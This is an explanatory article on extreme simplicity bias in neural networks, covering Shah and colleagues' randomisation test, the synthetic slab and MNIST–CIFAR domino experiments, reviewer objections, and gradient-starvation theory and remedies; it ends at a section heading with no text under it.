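# Extreme simplicity bias: why neural networks ignore complex features that predict equally well

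## What is simplicity bias, and how is a network's reliance on a feature measured?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions when more complex ones would fit the training data equally well. In its extreme form, a network relies entirely on the simplest sufficient feature and does not respond to the others, even when each of them also predicts the right answer perfectly. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) described and named this extreme form in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. To their knowledge, earlier work had discussed only the benefits of simplicity bias.

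### Classifiers, features and margins

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Shah and colleagues use the example of telling white swans from bears. A neural network classifies a photograph by computing a score, called a logit, from the pixels and many adjustable weights. With two classes, a positive score can mean swan and a negative one bear.

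Training begins with random weights. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small random batch of labelled photographs and calculates how changing each weight would affect the loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the labels. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch. After many steps, a large network usually labels all the training photographs correctly. The procedure doesn't specify which property of the photographs the scores should depend on.

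Any part or property of the input that helps to predict the label is a feature. Swans and bears differ in colour and in shape. Suppose that measurements of both run from −1 to +1, with white and swan-shaped at the positive end, and take four animals:

| Animal | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Swan 1 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Swan 2 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Bear 1 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Bear 2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. Either feature alone separates the classes, so the two are equally predictive. The table doesn't show how much work it takes to compute each feature's value from the image. Averaging the pixels roughly gives colour, while shape takes a nonlinear combination of edges and outlines. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use the term availability for how easily a network can extract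 a feature from the input.

The decision boundary is the surface where the score is zero and the label flips. If a network uses colour alone, its boundary on a plot of colour against shape is a straight line at colour zero. Shah and colleagues define a feature as simpler if the boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as that feature allows. Other researchers define simplicity differently, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several notions that do not coincide.

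The margin is the smallest distance from any data point to the boundary. The colour-only boundary has a margin of 0.6, the distance to Bear 1. The boundary where colour plus shape equals zero is at least 0.99 from each of the four animals, so their measurements could change more before a label changed. For robustness, a classifier should therefore use both features.

A second reason not to depend on colour is that it stops working in the Arctic, where the bears are white. Colour is then a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but not in the conditions where the model is used. Shape is the core feature, which defines the task and keeps predicting the label when conditions change. Researchers often measure the harm from relying on a spurious feature by sorting test images into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature (white swans, black swans, dark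 bears, white bears), and reporting worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group. A common benchmark, Waterbirds, combines photographs of land birds and water birds with land or water backgrounds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the sizes of its training groups: 3,498 and 1,057 images in which bird and background match, and 184 and 56 in which they do not. A network that used only the background could still label about 95% of the training images correctly.

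### Why researchers first welcomed the bias

Large networks have more weights than training examples, so classical statistics suggests that they should memorise their data and do badly on anything new. In practice they often do very well, even though training can produce networks that memorise. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) points to earlier experiments in which networks fitted pure noise without needing much longer to train. Something must therefore steer training towards solutions that carry over to new data, and a bias towards simple solutions was an attractive candidate.

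Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. The training data gave the right answer for 64 of the 128 possible inputs, and the network had to predict the other 64. There are 2^64 (roughly 2 × 10^19) ways to fill in those answers, all consistent with the training data, so a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance. Networks did far better than chance when the target function was simple. When the researchers weakened the bias toward simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution, errors on the simpler targets rose significantly. Both versions performed poorly on very complex targets. The bias seems to help to the extent that the right answer is itself simple.

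Shah and colleagues objected that the favourable studies had considered only settings in which all the predictive features were simple, so those studies could not show a network ignoring a complex one. They also saw a conflict between the theory and how real networks behave. One line of theory explained good generalisation by proving that linear networks trained with SGD converge to the boundary with the largest margin. A classifier with a large margin should be robust, but real networks are not. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image (adversarial perturbations) change the label a network assigns, and accuracy can fall sharply when the data come from a new source. If a network relies on the simple feature and gives up a larger margin, simplicity bias could explain both the high test scores and the brittleness. Shah and colleagues offered this as a conjecture for data beyond their own.

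Some recent papers still see benefits in simplicity bias. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) treats it as more of a design goal than a bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, call it double-edged because it can draw a network to a simple shortcut but can also keep it from relying on complicated cues that hold only in the training environment.

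### Learned first, preferred, or the only one used

Three claims circulate under the name of simplicity bias, and evidence for one can easily pass for evidence for another.

One is that networks learn simple features first. Arpit and colleagues trained networks from 100 random starts, each for a single pass through the data. On real images, the networks classified many examples consistently right or consistently wrong, which suggests that each run had learned the same easy patterns. On noise, examples differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. Their measure, I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L), is the information that the network's prediction F carries about the label Y, minus the information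 F still adds once the linear classifier's prediction L is known. On a task made from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the label at the end of the first phase of training. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have accounted for 31%.

With further training, those networks kept the linear rule and also learned to correct its errors, so they do not seem to have neglected more complex features. However, the linear rule had left errors for those features to fix. The order of learning does not show what happens when the simple feature leaves no errors. *Position* (2026) also questions the evidence on order, because networks may actually be biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, and in natural data these may happen to be the simple ones.

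A trained network shows a preference when its output depends more on the simpler or more available of two equally predictive features. Hermann and colleagues measure this preference on a scale from −1 to +1. They compute a score by comparing the network's decisions on a grid of test points with two rules that each use only one feature, then subtract the statistically optimal classifier's score. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the more available one. One example network scored 0.53, which means it relied heavily on the more available feature, though the other still had some influence.

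Simplicity bias is extreme only when the network ignores the complex feature completely. A network that ignores shape, for example, gives a white bear the same score as a swan of the same colour. A network with a weaker bias could learn colour first, add shape later and end up using both. It could also weight colour more heavily than shape and still give a white bear a lower score than a white swan. Extreme simplicity bias is a strong claim that is easy to refute, because it is false if changing the shape changes the outputs.

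### The randomisation test

Reliance is the degree to which a network's output changes when one breaks the link between a feature and the label. Shah and colleagues define a test of it for any set S of input coordinates, which may be a single number in synthetic data or half the pixels of an image. Draw a labelled example (x, y). Draw a second example independently, keep only its S coordinates, and discard the rest of it, label included. Put those coordinates in place of the first example's own and leave everything else as it was. The S-randomised accuracy of a classifier f is the share of these hybrids that it labels correctly:

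S-randomised accuracy = Pr[ f(S from the second example, all else from the first) = y ]

In the hybrids S carries no information about y, although every value of S is one that really occurs in the data.

To try this on colour, we give Swan 1 the colour of Swan 2, Swan 2 the colour of Bear 1, Bear 1 the colour of Bear 2, and Bear 2 the colour of Swan 1. One network uses colour as its score, and another uses the sum of colour and shape.

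| Animal | Own colour | Borrowed colour | Score, colour only | Score, colour plus shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swan 1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| Swan 2 | +0.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 (wrong) | +0.2 |
| Bear 1 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Bear 2 | −0.8 | +0.9 | +0.9 (wrong) | +0.3 (wrong) |

Exchanging colours reorders the colour-only network's four scores, so it now gets two of the four animals right, an accuracy of 0.5. This is the expected accuracy for two equally common classes, because the borrowed colour comes from the wrong class half the time. If the animals exchange shapes instead, this network's scores stay at +0.9, +0.7, −0.6 and −0.8 and its accuracy stays at 1.0. Together, these results show extreme simplicity bias, with the network relying only on colour and its scores unaffected by shape. The network that adds the two features drops to an accuracy of 0.75 under either exchange.

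Accuracy alone can fail to reveal that a network uses a feature. A network that scores animals by colour plus a tenth of shape also falls to an accuracy of 0.5 in the colour exchange, although shape affects its scores. One that scores them by colour plus twice the shape still labels all four correctly in the same exchange, although it uses colour. Shah and colleagues therefore also examine the distribution of the logits and the AUC, which summarises how well the scores rank one class above the other (0.5 for a random ranking, 1.0 for a perfect one). They infer that a network relies exclusively on S when randomising S brings accuracy and AUC to 0.5 and leaves the logits randomly shuffled across the two classes. They infer that it is invariant to the remaining features when randomising those changes neither accuracy nor AUC and leaves the logit distribution essentially identical.

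The test is still in use under the name permutation feature importance. Marty and colleagues shuffle one feature across the test set and report the drop in accuracy, where a larger drop indicates greater reliance on that feature.

An alternative is to blank the feature out. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) did this with domino images, which stack two pictures, each predictive of the label. With the spurious top half set to zero, accuracy stayed above 98% if the spurious picture was harder to learn than the core one, and generally fell to around 50% if it was easier. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a network can still use the top half after it has been blanked. If that half normally shows a handwritten 0 or 1, the network may treat an empty half as a 1, since a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Randomising the feature avoids this problem, but it produces combinations that were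 not in the training data, such as a white bear.

### Reliance and decodability

These tests all measure a network's outputs, but another kind of experiment measures decodability, which is how well a simple classifier can read a feature from the network's internal activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) froze a network, recorded the activations of one layer, and trained a linear classifier to recover colour, shape or texture from them.

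A feature can be decoded from a network's activations even if the network doesn't rely on it. For example, Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an image classifier, even though its outputs had nothing to do with any task. Extreme simplicity bias concerns reliance, so a network can have it even when the complex feature can still be decoded. Kirichenko and colleagues found roughly this in trained networks that had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, where a linear classifier could still recover the core feature.

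## What did the original experiments find?

The randomisation test needs data in which several features predict the label and we know beforehand which is simplest. Nobody can list all the cues in photographs of swans and bears, let alone rank the cues by complexity, so Shah and colleagues built their own datasets, some from numbers and others from pairs of pictures.

### Features of known complexity

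In the synthetic datasets, each input is a list of numbers between −1 and +1, and each number (a coordinate) is one feature. On a linear coordinate, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold at zero separates them. On a k-slab coordinate, the classes alternate along the line in k intervals, and separating them takes k − 1 thresholds. The gap between neighbouring intervals is 0.2, as wide as the gap on the linear coordinate. A 5-slab coordinate has this layout:

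| Interval | Class | Share of that class |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.76 | A | 1/8 |
| −0.56 to −0.32 | B | 1/2 |
| −0.12 to 0.12 | A | 3/4 |
| 0.32 to 0.56 | B | 1/2 |
| 0.76 to 1 | A | 1/8 |

The outermost intervals hold few points so that the two classes have equal variance, and the layout is symmetric, so both classes have an average of zero. The best single threshold is just beside the middle interval, with 7/8 of class A on one side and half of class B on the other, which labels about 69% of the points correctly. Four thresholds are enough to label every point correctly.

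Shah and colleagues combined these coordinates into several datasets, and the main result comes from two of them. LMS-5 has one linear coordinate, and the rest are 5-slabs. MS-(5,7) has one 5-slab, and the rest are 7-slabs. Most experiments used 50 coordinates, so there was usually one simple feature and 49 complex ones.

Any one coordinate is enough to predict the label with 100% accuracy, and within a class the coordinates are independent of one another. A network that used all of them would have a much larger margin, because many coordinates would have to change before its prediction flipped.

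### One simple coordinate against many complex ones

Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks (which slide small filters along the input) and GRUs (which read the input piece by piece as a sequence), each with one layer and with two. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which is about 0.5 for a random ranking when the classes are equally common. On LMS-5, randomising the linear coordinate left all six networks with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than random, while randomising every 5-slab at once left the AUC at 1.00. On MS-(5,7), randomising the single 5-slab gave an AUC of 0.50, and randomising all the 7-slabs gave 1.00.

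MS-(5,7) is the more informative dataset, because the LMS-5 result alone could mean that networks learn only linear rules. No linear rule solves MS-(5,7), and the networks trained on it used only the 5-slab, the feature they had ignored on LMS-5. The 5-slab needs four thresholds, and they ignored the coordinates that needed six. Whether a network uses a feature therefore depends on which other features are available, as well as on how complex the feature is.

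An AUC of 1.00 does not rule out a slight influence from the slabs, because randomising them could bring the two classes' scores closer together without changing their order. Shah and colleagues checked for this in a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 100 units. After they randomised all the complex coordinates, the logits for the positive examples had essentially the same distribution as before. They also plotted the network's decision boundary against the simple coordinate and the most influential complex one, and found that it depended only on the simple coordinate.

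Shah and colleagues also tested whether the networks could learn the slabs from this amount of data. They removed the simple coordinate and trained on the same number of examples, and the networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs. This shows that the networks ignored the slabs only when something simpler was present.

Adding more complex features did not help either. A fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units, given one simple feature and 249 complex ones, still relied only on the simple one. Shah and colleagues also found the effect with just two features, one linear coordinate and one 7-slab. Randomising the linear coordinate brought the AUC to 0.51, while randomising the slab left it at 1.00.

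### A digit above a photograph

For a test closer to real image recognition, Shah and colleagues made domino images, each with a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs the digit 0 with photographs of automobiles, and the other pairs the digit 1 with photographs of trucks. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 64 pixels high and 32 wide. Shah and colleagues added a border to each digit and copied it into three colour channels to match the size and format of the photographs.

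The digit is meant to correspond to the linear coordinate and the photograph to a slab. When a reviewer asked whether MNIST is simpler than CIFAR-10, the researchers compared them directly. A linear model scored 99.9% on the digit halves alone and 68.9% on the photograph halves alone. GoogLeNet, a deeper convolutional image classifier, did much better on the photograph halves alone, reaching 95.4%.

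On the complete dominoes, GoogLeNet and three other well-known image classifiers all reached 100% accuracy. The randomisation test gave these AUCs:

| Randomised half | DenseNet121 | GoogLeNet | MobileNetV2 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GoogLeNet's ranking of the images was almost random after the digits became useless, which suggests that it made little use of the photographs. The distribution of its logits also hardly changed when the photographs were random, which supports this interpretation.

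Shah and colleagues repeated the test with two other sets of classes. One set contrasted digit 1 above an automobile with digit 4 above a truck, and the other contrasted digit 0 above an airplane with digit 1 above a ship. Across all three sets, the average AUC was between 0.50 and 0.54 with random digits and always 1.00 with random photographs. Some of the averages with random digits are a little above chance, so they do not rule out slight reliance on the photographs, but the results with random photographs showed no sign of it.

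One table in the paper's appendix appears to contradict these results, probably because its heading names the randomised CIFAR-10 halves instead of the MNIST halves. Under that heading, the table lists accuracies near 0.5 for three of these networks, which would mean that they depended on the photographs. The accompanying text cites the same figures as evidence that the networks relied only on the digits.

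A network of this kind is just as confident about a contradictory image, such as a 0 above a truck, as about one whose halves match. Shah and colleagues point out that methods that use a network's output scores to detect unfamiliar inputs could therefore miss an obviously strange image, because the strange part doesn't affect the scores.

### Repeats with other pictures and longer training

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, extended the dominoes to collages of four greyscale pictures. They added house numbers from the SVHN dataset and clothing from Fashion-MNIST to the digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. All four parts predicted the label in the 51,200 training collages. Each of four test sets kept one part predictive and randomised the rest. The researchers trained 32 small networks from different random starting weights and repeated the experiment five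 times.

For each test set, the table compares the best of the 32 networks with a network of the same architecture trained on data where only the corresponding part predicts the label.

| Predictive part at test time | Trained with only this part predictive | Best of 32, trained with all four predictive |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| SVHN house number | 89.7% | 50.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 77.4% | 51.2% |
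| CIFAR-10 photograph | 68.7% | 50.1% |

The bottom row is weak evidence because networks this small learn little from such heavily shrunken photographs, even without competition. The house numbers are a better test because the architecture can learn them to almost 90% accuracy, yet none of the 32 networks did better than chance with them once a digit was available. Every part was grey, so colour cannot explain the preference.

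Early stopping does not seem to explain the original result. Shah and colleagues trained for at most 500 passes through the data and stopped early if the training loss fell below 0.01. A network that learns the digits quickly might reach that point before it has had time to learn the photographs. However, Teney and colleagues trained on these collages for a fixed 65 passes, without stopping early, and got the same result. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), which also used MNIST digits as the simple feature, reports that accuracy on test images where the digits no longer helped did not rise late in training. Neither experiment can exclude a change after much longer training.

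Other researchers have adapted the dominoes. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) pairs each of the ten digits with one of the ten CIFAR-10 categories to test a training method intended to make networks use both halves. Kirichenko and colleagues kept a 0 or 1 on top and made one version with a coat or dress below and another with a 7 or 9. In the version with two digits, the halves come from the same source and differ mainly in how hard the two classes are to tell apart.

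### What the design cannot separate

In the training dominoes, the digit and the photograph always correspond to the same label. Once a network can recognize the digit, it makes no training errors, so the photograph can't help correct any. Features in natural data rarely match this perfectly, and even the Waterbirds training set contains exceptions that a network gets wrong if it ignores the bird. The domino result does not show what happens when there are such exceptions. Shah and colleagues tested a noisy version of the linear coordinate, but only in synthetic data.

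Because the two features agree perfectly, the training data also give no reason to prefer one over the other. Teney and colleagues illustrate this with birds photographed against blue sky. If shape and background predict the label equally well, the same images could be used for a task about birds or one about backgrounds. A network that uses only the digit has made no mistake by the standard of its training data. Its choice reveals a bias in the learning procedure, but calling that choice wrong requires outside knowledge of what the label should mean.

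Position is a second difficulty. The digit is always at the top and the photograph always at the bottom, so the domino experiment alone cannot distinguish a network that ignores the photograph from one that ignores the bottom of the image. Teney and colleagues created a version of their collages with the four parts in random order, which would help to separate these explanations, but ran their experiments on the version with a constant order. The synthetic data provide some reassurance, because a coordinate's position makes no difference in a fully connected network with random starting weights and so cannot explain why the network picks the linear coordinate.

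The dominoes show that networks can ignore a highly predictive part of an image, but they do not isolate simplicity as the cause, because the two halves differ in much more than the complexity of the boundary they require. The digits are grey, with strong contrast and an empty border, and one 0 looks much like another, while automobiles vary in colour, angle and background. A network may not need to recognise the digit's shape, because the number of white pixels may often be enough to tell a 0 from a 1. The halves are also not quite equally useful in practice. GoogLeNet still made errors on 4.6% of images when given the photographs alone, while a linear model made almost none on the digits.

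The synthetic datasets come closer to isolating the effect of complexity, because their coordinates share the same range and the same gap between classes. LMS-5 still leaves one other difference, since the two classes have different averages on the linear coordinate but the same average on every slab coordinate. The networks might therefore be responding to the averages rather than the number of thresholds. In MS-(5,7), the averages and variances are equal on all coordinates, so the preference for the 5-slab coordinate is the paper's best evidence that complexity itself matters.

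How a synthetic dataset is built can affect the strength of the bias. In *Unraveling the Complexities of Simplicity Bias*, Gong and Fu (2023) revisited the claim that networks prefer simple but noisy features to complex ones that predict better. They found that enlarging the training set or adding more informative features helped less than balancing the data's modes (its separate clusters) or distorting the simple feature. The intervals of a slab are also clusters, and those of a 5-slab are far from balanced, since the middle interval holds three quarters of one class. Some of the difficulty of slabs may therefore come from how few examples fall in the outer intervals rather than from the number of thresholds.

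### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS accepted Shah and colleagues' paper in 2020 and published four reviews of it, along with a summary by the meta-reviewer, who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. The reviewers largely accepted the experimental results, and one found no real weaknesses. Most of the criticism concerned how far the conclusions applied beyond the constructed data.

The third reviewer objected that one can always construct a dataset on which a given bias fails. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method is better than all others on every possible problem. The researchers replied that they had modelled the slab data on earlier findings about real tasks, such as language models that rely on syntax where they should use meaning, and had not searched for a worst case. The reviewer raised the paper's score by one point but did not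 consider the argument decisive.

The objection is sound about harm, because a dataset built to contain a misleading shortcut cannot show how often natural data contain one. It is weaker against the finding that the bias is extreme. The theorems guarantee that a learner that prefers simplicity will fail on some dataset, but they do not imply that a network will ignore 249 perfectly predictive features in favour of one.

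The first reviewer objected to the preprint abstract's claim that extreme simplicity bias "explains" why small adversarial perturbations and shifts in the data degrade a model's performance. The reviewer considered experiments on toy data only a step towards understanding these failures. The researchers replied that simplicity bias was one of several contributing factors and promised to state that their results hold for the proposed datasets. The reviewer was not satisfied and lowered the score by one point. The meta-reviewer required Shah and colleagues to tone down the claims and suggested moving the section on robustness into the discussion and clearly marking it as speculative.

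The meta-reviewer also asked what counts as a feature in a natural image, and suggested a pixel, a patch or the output of a filter. The dominoes avoid this problem because their makers know where each feature begins and ends. In a photograph of a bird, the outline, the plumage and the water behind it overlap, so nobody can replace one at random without disturbing the others. This makes the randomisation test much harder to apply outside constructed data.

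The second reviewer doubted that SGD caused the simplicity bias. Earlier work had shown that a modified loss function could make networks learn more than the simplest solution, so the usual cross-entropy loss might be partly responsible. The researchers said they would test the modified loss on their synthetic data. The reviewer also corrected the claim that earlier papers had discussed only the benefits of simplicity bias, since a paper on "shortcut learning" had already described its harms.

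Finally, the meta-reviewer questioned the role of the number of coordinates, d. The paper also proves that a network with one hidden layer, trained on a simplified relative of LMS-5, will rely on the linear coordinate. The proof assumes that d is greater than exp((8c/η)²), where η is the learning rate and c is a constant. Even with an unrealistically large learning rate of 1, and c set to 10, d would have to exceed e^6400, far more than the number of coordinates in any experiment. The theorem does not apply to two coordinates, so the evidence for that case is the experiment with one linear coordinate and one 7-slab.

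## Why does gradient descent settle on the simplest feature?

Gradient descent adjusts each weight based only on its immediate effect on the loss, so the network learns a feature that lowers the loss at once sooner than one that helps only after several weights have changed together. Once the network classifies the training data correctly with the first feature, little loss remains, so further training does little to teach it the second. Researchers have proved versions of both steps, though mostly for networks much simpler than those in the domino experiments.

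### The head start

Shah and colleagues analysed a simplified dataset that they call linear-slab-noise. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and either of the first two coordinates is enough to determine it:

| Label y | x₁ (linear) | x₂ (3-slab) | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1/4 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 1/4 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first coordinate equals the label. The second also determines the label, because it is zero for negative examples and nonzero for positive ones, but separating the classes with it takes two thresholds. The other d − 2 coordinates are random noise.

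The average of y·x₁ is 1. The average of y·x₂ is (1/4)(+1) + (1/4)(−1) + (1/2)(0) = 0, so x₂ has no linear correlation with the label, even though it determines the label.

The network has one hidden layer of k units. Each unit multiplies the coordinates by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (the ReLU function). The score f(x) is the sum of the units' outputs, each multiplied by a fixed number v, either +1/√k or −1/√k. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). The signed score y·f(x) is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The hinge loss gives equal influence to all examples whose signed score is below 1.

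One training step with step size η changes a unit's weight on x₁, w₁, by ηv times the average of y·x₁ over the batch, where examples that do not activate the unit count as zero. Weights start tiny and random, so about half the examples activate any given unit. Since y·x₁ is always 1, w₁ changes by about ηv/2.

The same rule applies to the weight on x₂, but there the examples with x₂ = +1 and those with x₂ = −1 pull in opposite directions:

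change in w₂ = (ηv/4) × (share of the x₂ = +1 examples that activate the unit − share of the x₂ = −1 examples that do)

If w₂ were zero, the two shares would be equal and w₂ would not change. A small random w₂ makes the unit respond slightly more often to one group than the other, so the first change in w₂ is proportional to its initial value. With 10,000 coordinates, a typical w₂ is about a hundredth as large as the unit's noise weights taken together, and the shares differ by about 0.008. The change in w₂ is about 0.002ηv, which is about 250 times smaller than the change in w₁.

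After that first step, w₁ largely determines when a unit is active. A unit with positive v is active on nearly all positive examples, whether x₂ is +1 or −1, so their contributions to the gradient of w₂ cancel almost completely. A unit with negative v is active on negative examples, where x₂ is zero and contributes nothing to that gradient. The growing linear weight therefore removes most of the slab's remaining gradient, even while every example still has its full influence on training.

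### What the theorem covers

Shah and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem, under these conditions:

- The network has one hidden layer, and training changes only the weights of that layer.
- The initial weights are random with variance 1/(dk log⁴ d), which is very small when d is large.
- Training uses the hinge loss, a step size of at least order 1/√(log d), and at least on the order of d² examples.
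- Training takes a small number of steps, each on a fresh batch.

With high probability, the network then classifies almost all new examples correctly, and every hidden unit satisfies

|w₁| ≈ 2/√k and |w₂| ≤ C/(√(dk) · log d)

where C is a constant. The linear weight exceeds the slab weight by a factor of at least order √d, and the slab weight stays close to its tiny initial size. The result allows up to about d²/log d hidden units, so a lack of capacity does not explain why the network neglects the slab.

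The proof covers roughly the first 4/η steps of training. Each step raises the signed score of every example by about η/4, so the scores reach 1 at around the end of this period, and the hinge loss then stops producing a gradient. The theorem describes the network just before that point and does not cover later training.

It also cannot explain why networks preferred a 5-slab to 7-slabs, since neither kind has any linear correlation with the label.

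### Gradient starvation

Most classifiers train with the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). Unlike the hinge loss, it reduces an example's influence gradually as the signed score rises. The gradient for every weight includes a factor of 1/(1 + e^(y·f(x))) for each example:

| Signed score | Gradient weight of the example |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
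| 2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.00005 |

Suppose a network has used the digits to give every domino image a signed score of 5. The photographs still predict the label, but each image now contributes a gradient about 75 times smaller than at the start. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formalised this effect in *Gradient Starvation*, where learning one feature reduces the gradient available for learning another.

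They demonstrated it with two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. When the crescents overlapped slightly, so that no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. The researchers then shifted the points just enough to open a gap of 0.1 that a straight line could pass through. The network now separated the classes using only the horizontal axis. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, nor did weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout, batch normalisation, a different optimiser or a different architecture.

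This experiment isolates the second step well because the small shift hardly changes how hard either axis is to learn. It mainly changes whether the horizontal axis alone is enough to remove all the errors.

The accompanying theorem applies to a linearised network, an approximation for very wide networks in which the score is a linear function of the weights. Pezeshki and colleagues break the training data down into independent directions, each with a strength s, and measure the network's final response z to each direction. Direction 1 starves direction 2 if strengthening the first reduces the response to the second:

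dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

They prove this for two directions when the first is stronger and the two overlap slightly in the examples. If each example contained only one of the two, the examples containing the second would keep their full gradient weight after the network learned the first, so the second would not be starved. In a domino image both features are always present, so the overlap is much greater than the proof assumes.

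The theorem compares fully trained networks and does not track the gradient during training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the original paper never explicitly shows the gradients shrinking from one step to the next. The table of gradient weights follows from the logistic loss, but the theorem does not establish how much of the bias in a deep network comes from shrinking gradients.

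### Spectral decoupling

If high scores on the first feature starve the second, a natural remedy is to stop the scores from growing so high. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's scores:

loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) + (λ/2) Σ f(x)²

Without the penalty, an example's loss keeps falling as its signed score rises, so the network can keep reducing the loss with the feature it already uses. With λ = 0.01, the loss is lowest at a signed score of about 3.4. If a feature gives some examples a high score and others a barely positive one, scaling it cannot bring them all to this value, so the network can reduce the loss further by using a second feature to even out the scores.

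In the formal argument, the equations for the examples' gradient weights are linked under weight decay, so a strong direction can push down the weights of examples that also contain a weak one. In a linearised network, the new penalty cancels the linking terms, so each example's gradient weight evolves independently.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on coloured MNIST digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that used only shape could score at most 75%. Test accuracy was 23.7% with standard training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale digits.

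The network trained with spectral decoupling still used colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colours, its accuracy fell to 9.4%, the same as under standard training. However, it was much less confident in its colour-based answers, so the digit's shape could override them when it was present. The method seems to have worked by getting the network to use the complex feature, shape, as well as the simple one, colour.

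On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond from dark hair. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the method had four settings, tuned separately for each class. For the coloured digits, the researchers also had access to the test conditions when they chose the settings, which they acknowledge is not generally possible. Limiting the scores can therefore change which features a network relies on, but the method would probably work less well than it did here when nobody knows the spurious feature in advance.

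### Data that no straight line can separate

In linear-slab-noise data, a single threshold on one coordinate separates the classes, and the bias might depend on having such an easy solution. Tsoy and Konstantinov dropped this assumption in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, where they studied networks with one hidden layer, very small initial weights and cross-entropy loss, trained in infinitely small steps.

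While all the weights are tiny, every score is close to zero and every example has a gradient weight of about 0.5, so the hidden units hardly affect one another. Each unit turns towards a direction in which its output correlates strongly with the label, and its size grows exponentially at a rate set by that correlation. Exponential growth magnifies small differences in rate. A unit that grows twice as fast as another will be 10,000 times its initial size when the slower one is 100 times its own.

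Soon only the units pointing in the few directions with the highest correlation matter. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that these directions depend on the data, not on the number of hidden units, and that the units keep their directions while growing to an ordinary size. Adding units produces more copies of the same few directions, a form of the feature replication discussed later. This fits the earlier result that a much wider network still ignored the complex features.

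The researchers then followed training to its end on a pattern related to XOR ("exclusive or"). Positive examples cluster around two opposite points on one axis, and negative examples around two opposite points on a perpendicular axis, so no straight line separates them. The hidden units gather in four directions, one for each cluster, and these directions come to dominate the network completely as training continues. This last result assumes that a network with only four units converges to an evenly balanced solution, which simulations and a partial proof support. In a test with 4,096 hidden units, almost all ended up in the four predicted directions.

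Simplicity here means that the network uses few directions. The general theorem does not show that, when either of two features is enough to predict the label, the network will use the one with the simpler boundary.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) sets up that competition directly. Each input coordinate is +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two differ. The third coordinate is a linear shortcut that agrees with the label in most examples. The network again has one hidden layer, but ordinary SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss, without a linear approximation.

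Their proof contains both steps of the mechanism. At first, the weights on the shortcut grow exponentially, faster than any others. The examples that fit the shortcut then reach high signed scores, which slows all further learning while the weights for the first two coordinates are still small. If examples that contradict the shortcut are rare enough, the network reaches near 100% accuracy on the examples that fit it and near 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when there is enough data that the network would learn the XOR rule if the shortcut were absent.

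The share of exceptions must shrink towards zero as the number of coordinates grows, but the proof needs this strict limit only for its second step. The shortcut still grows rapidly early on when the share stays constant.

### Shortcuts as the fastest patterns to learn

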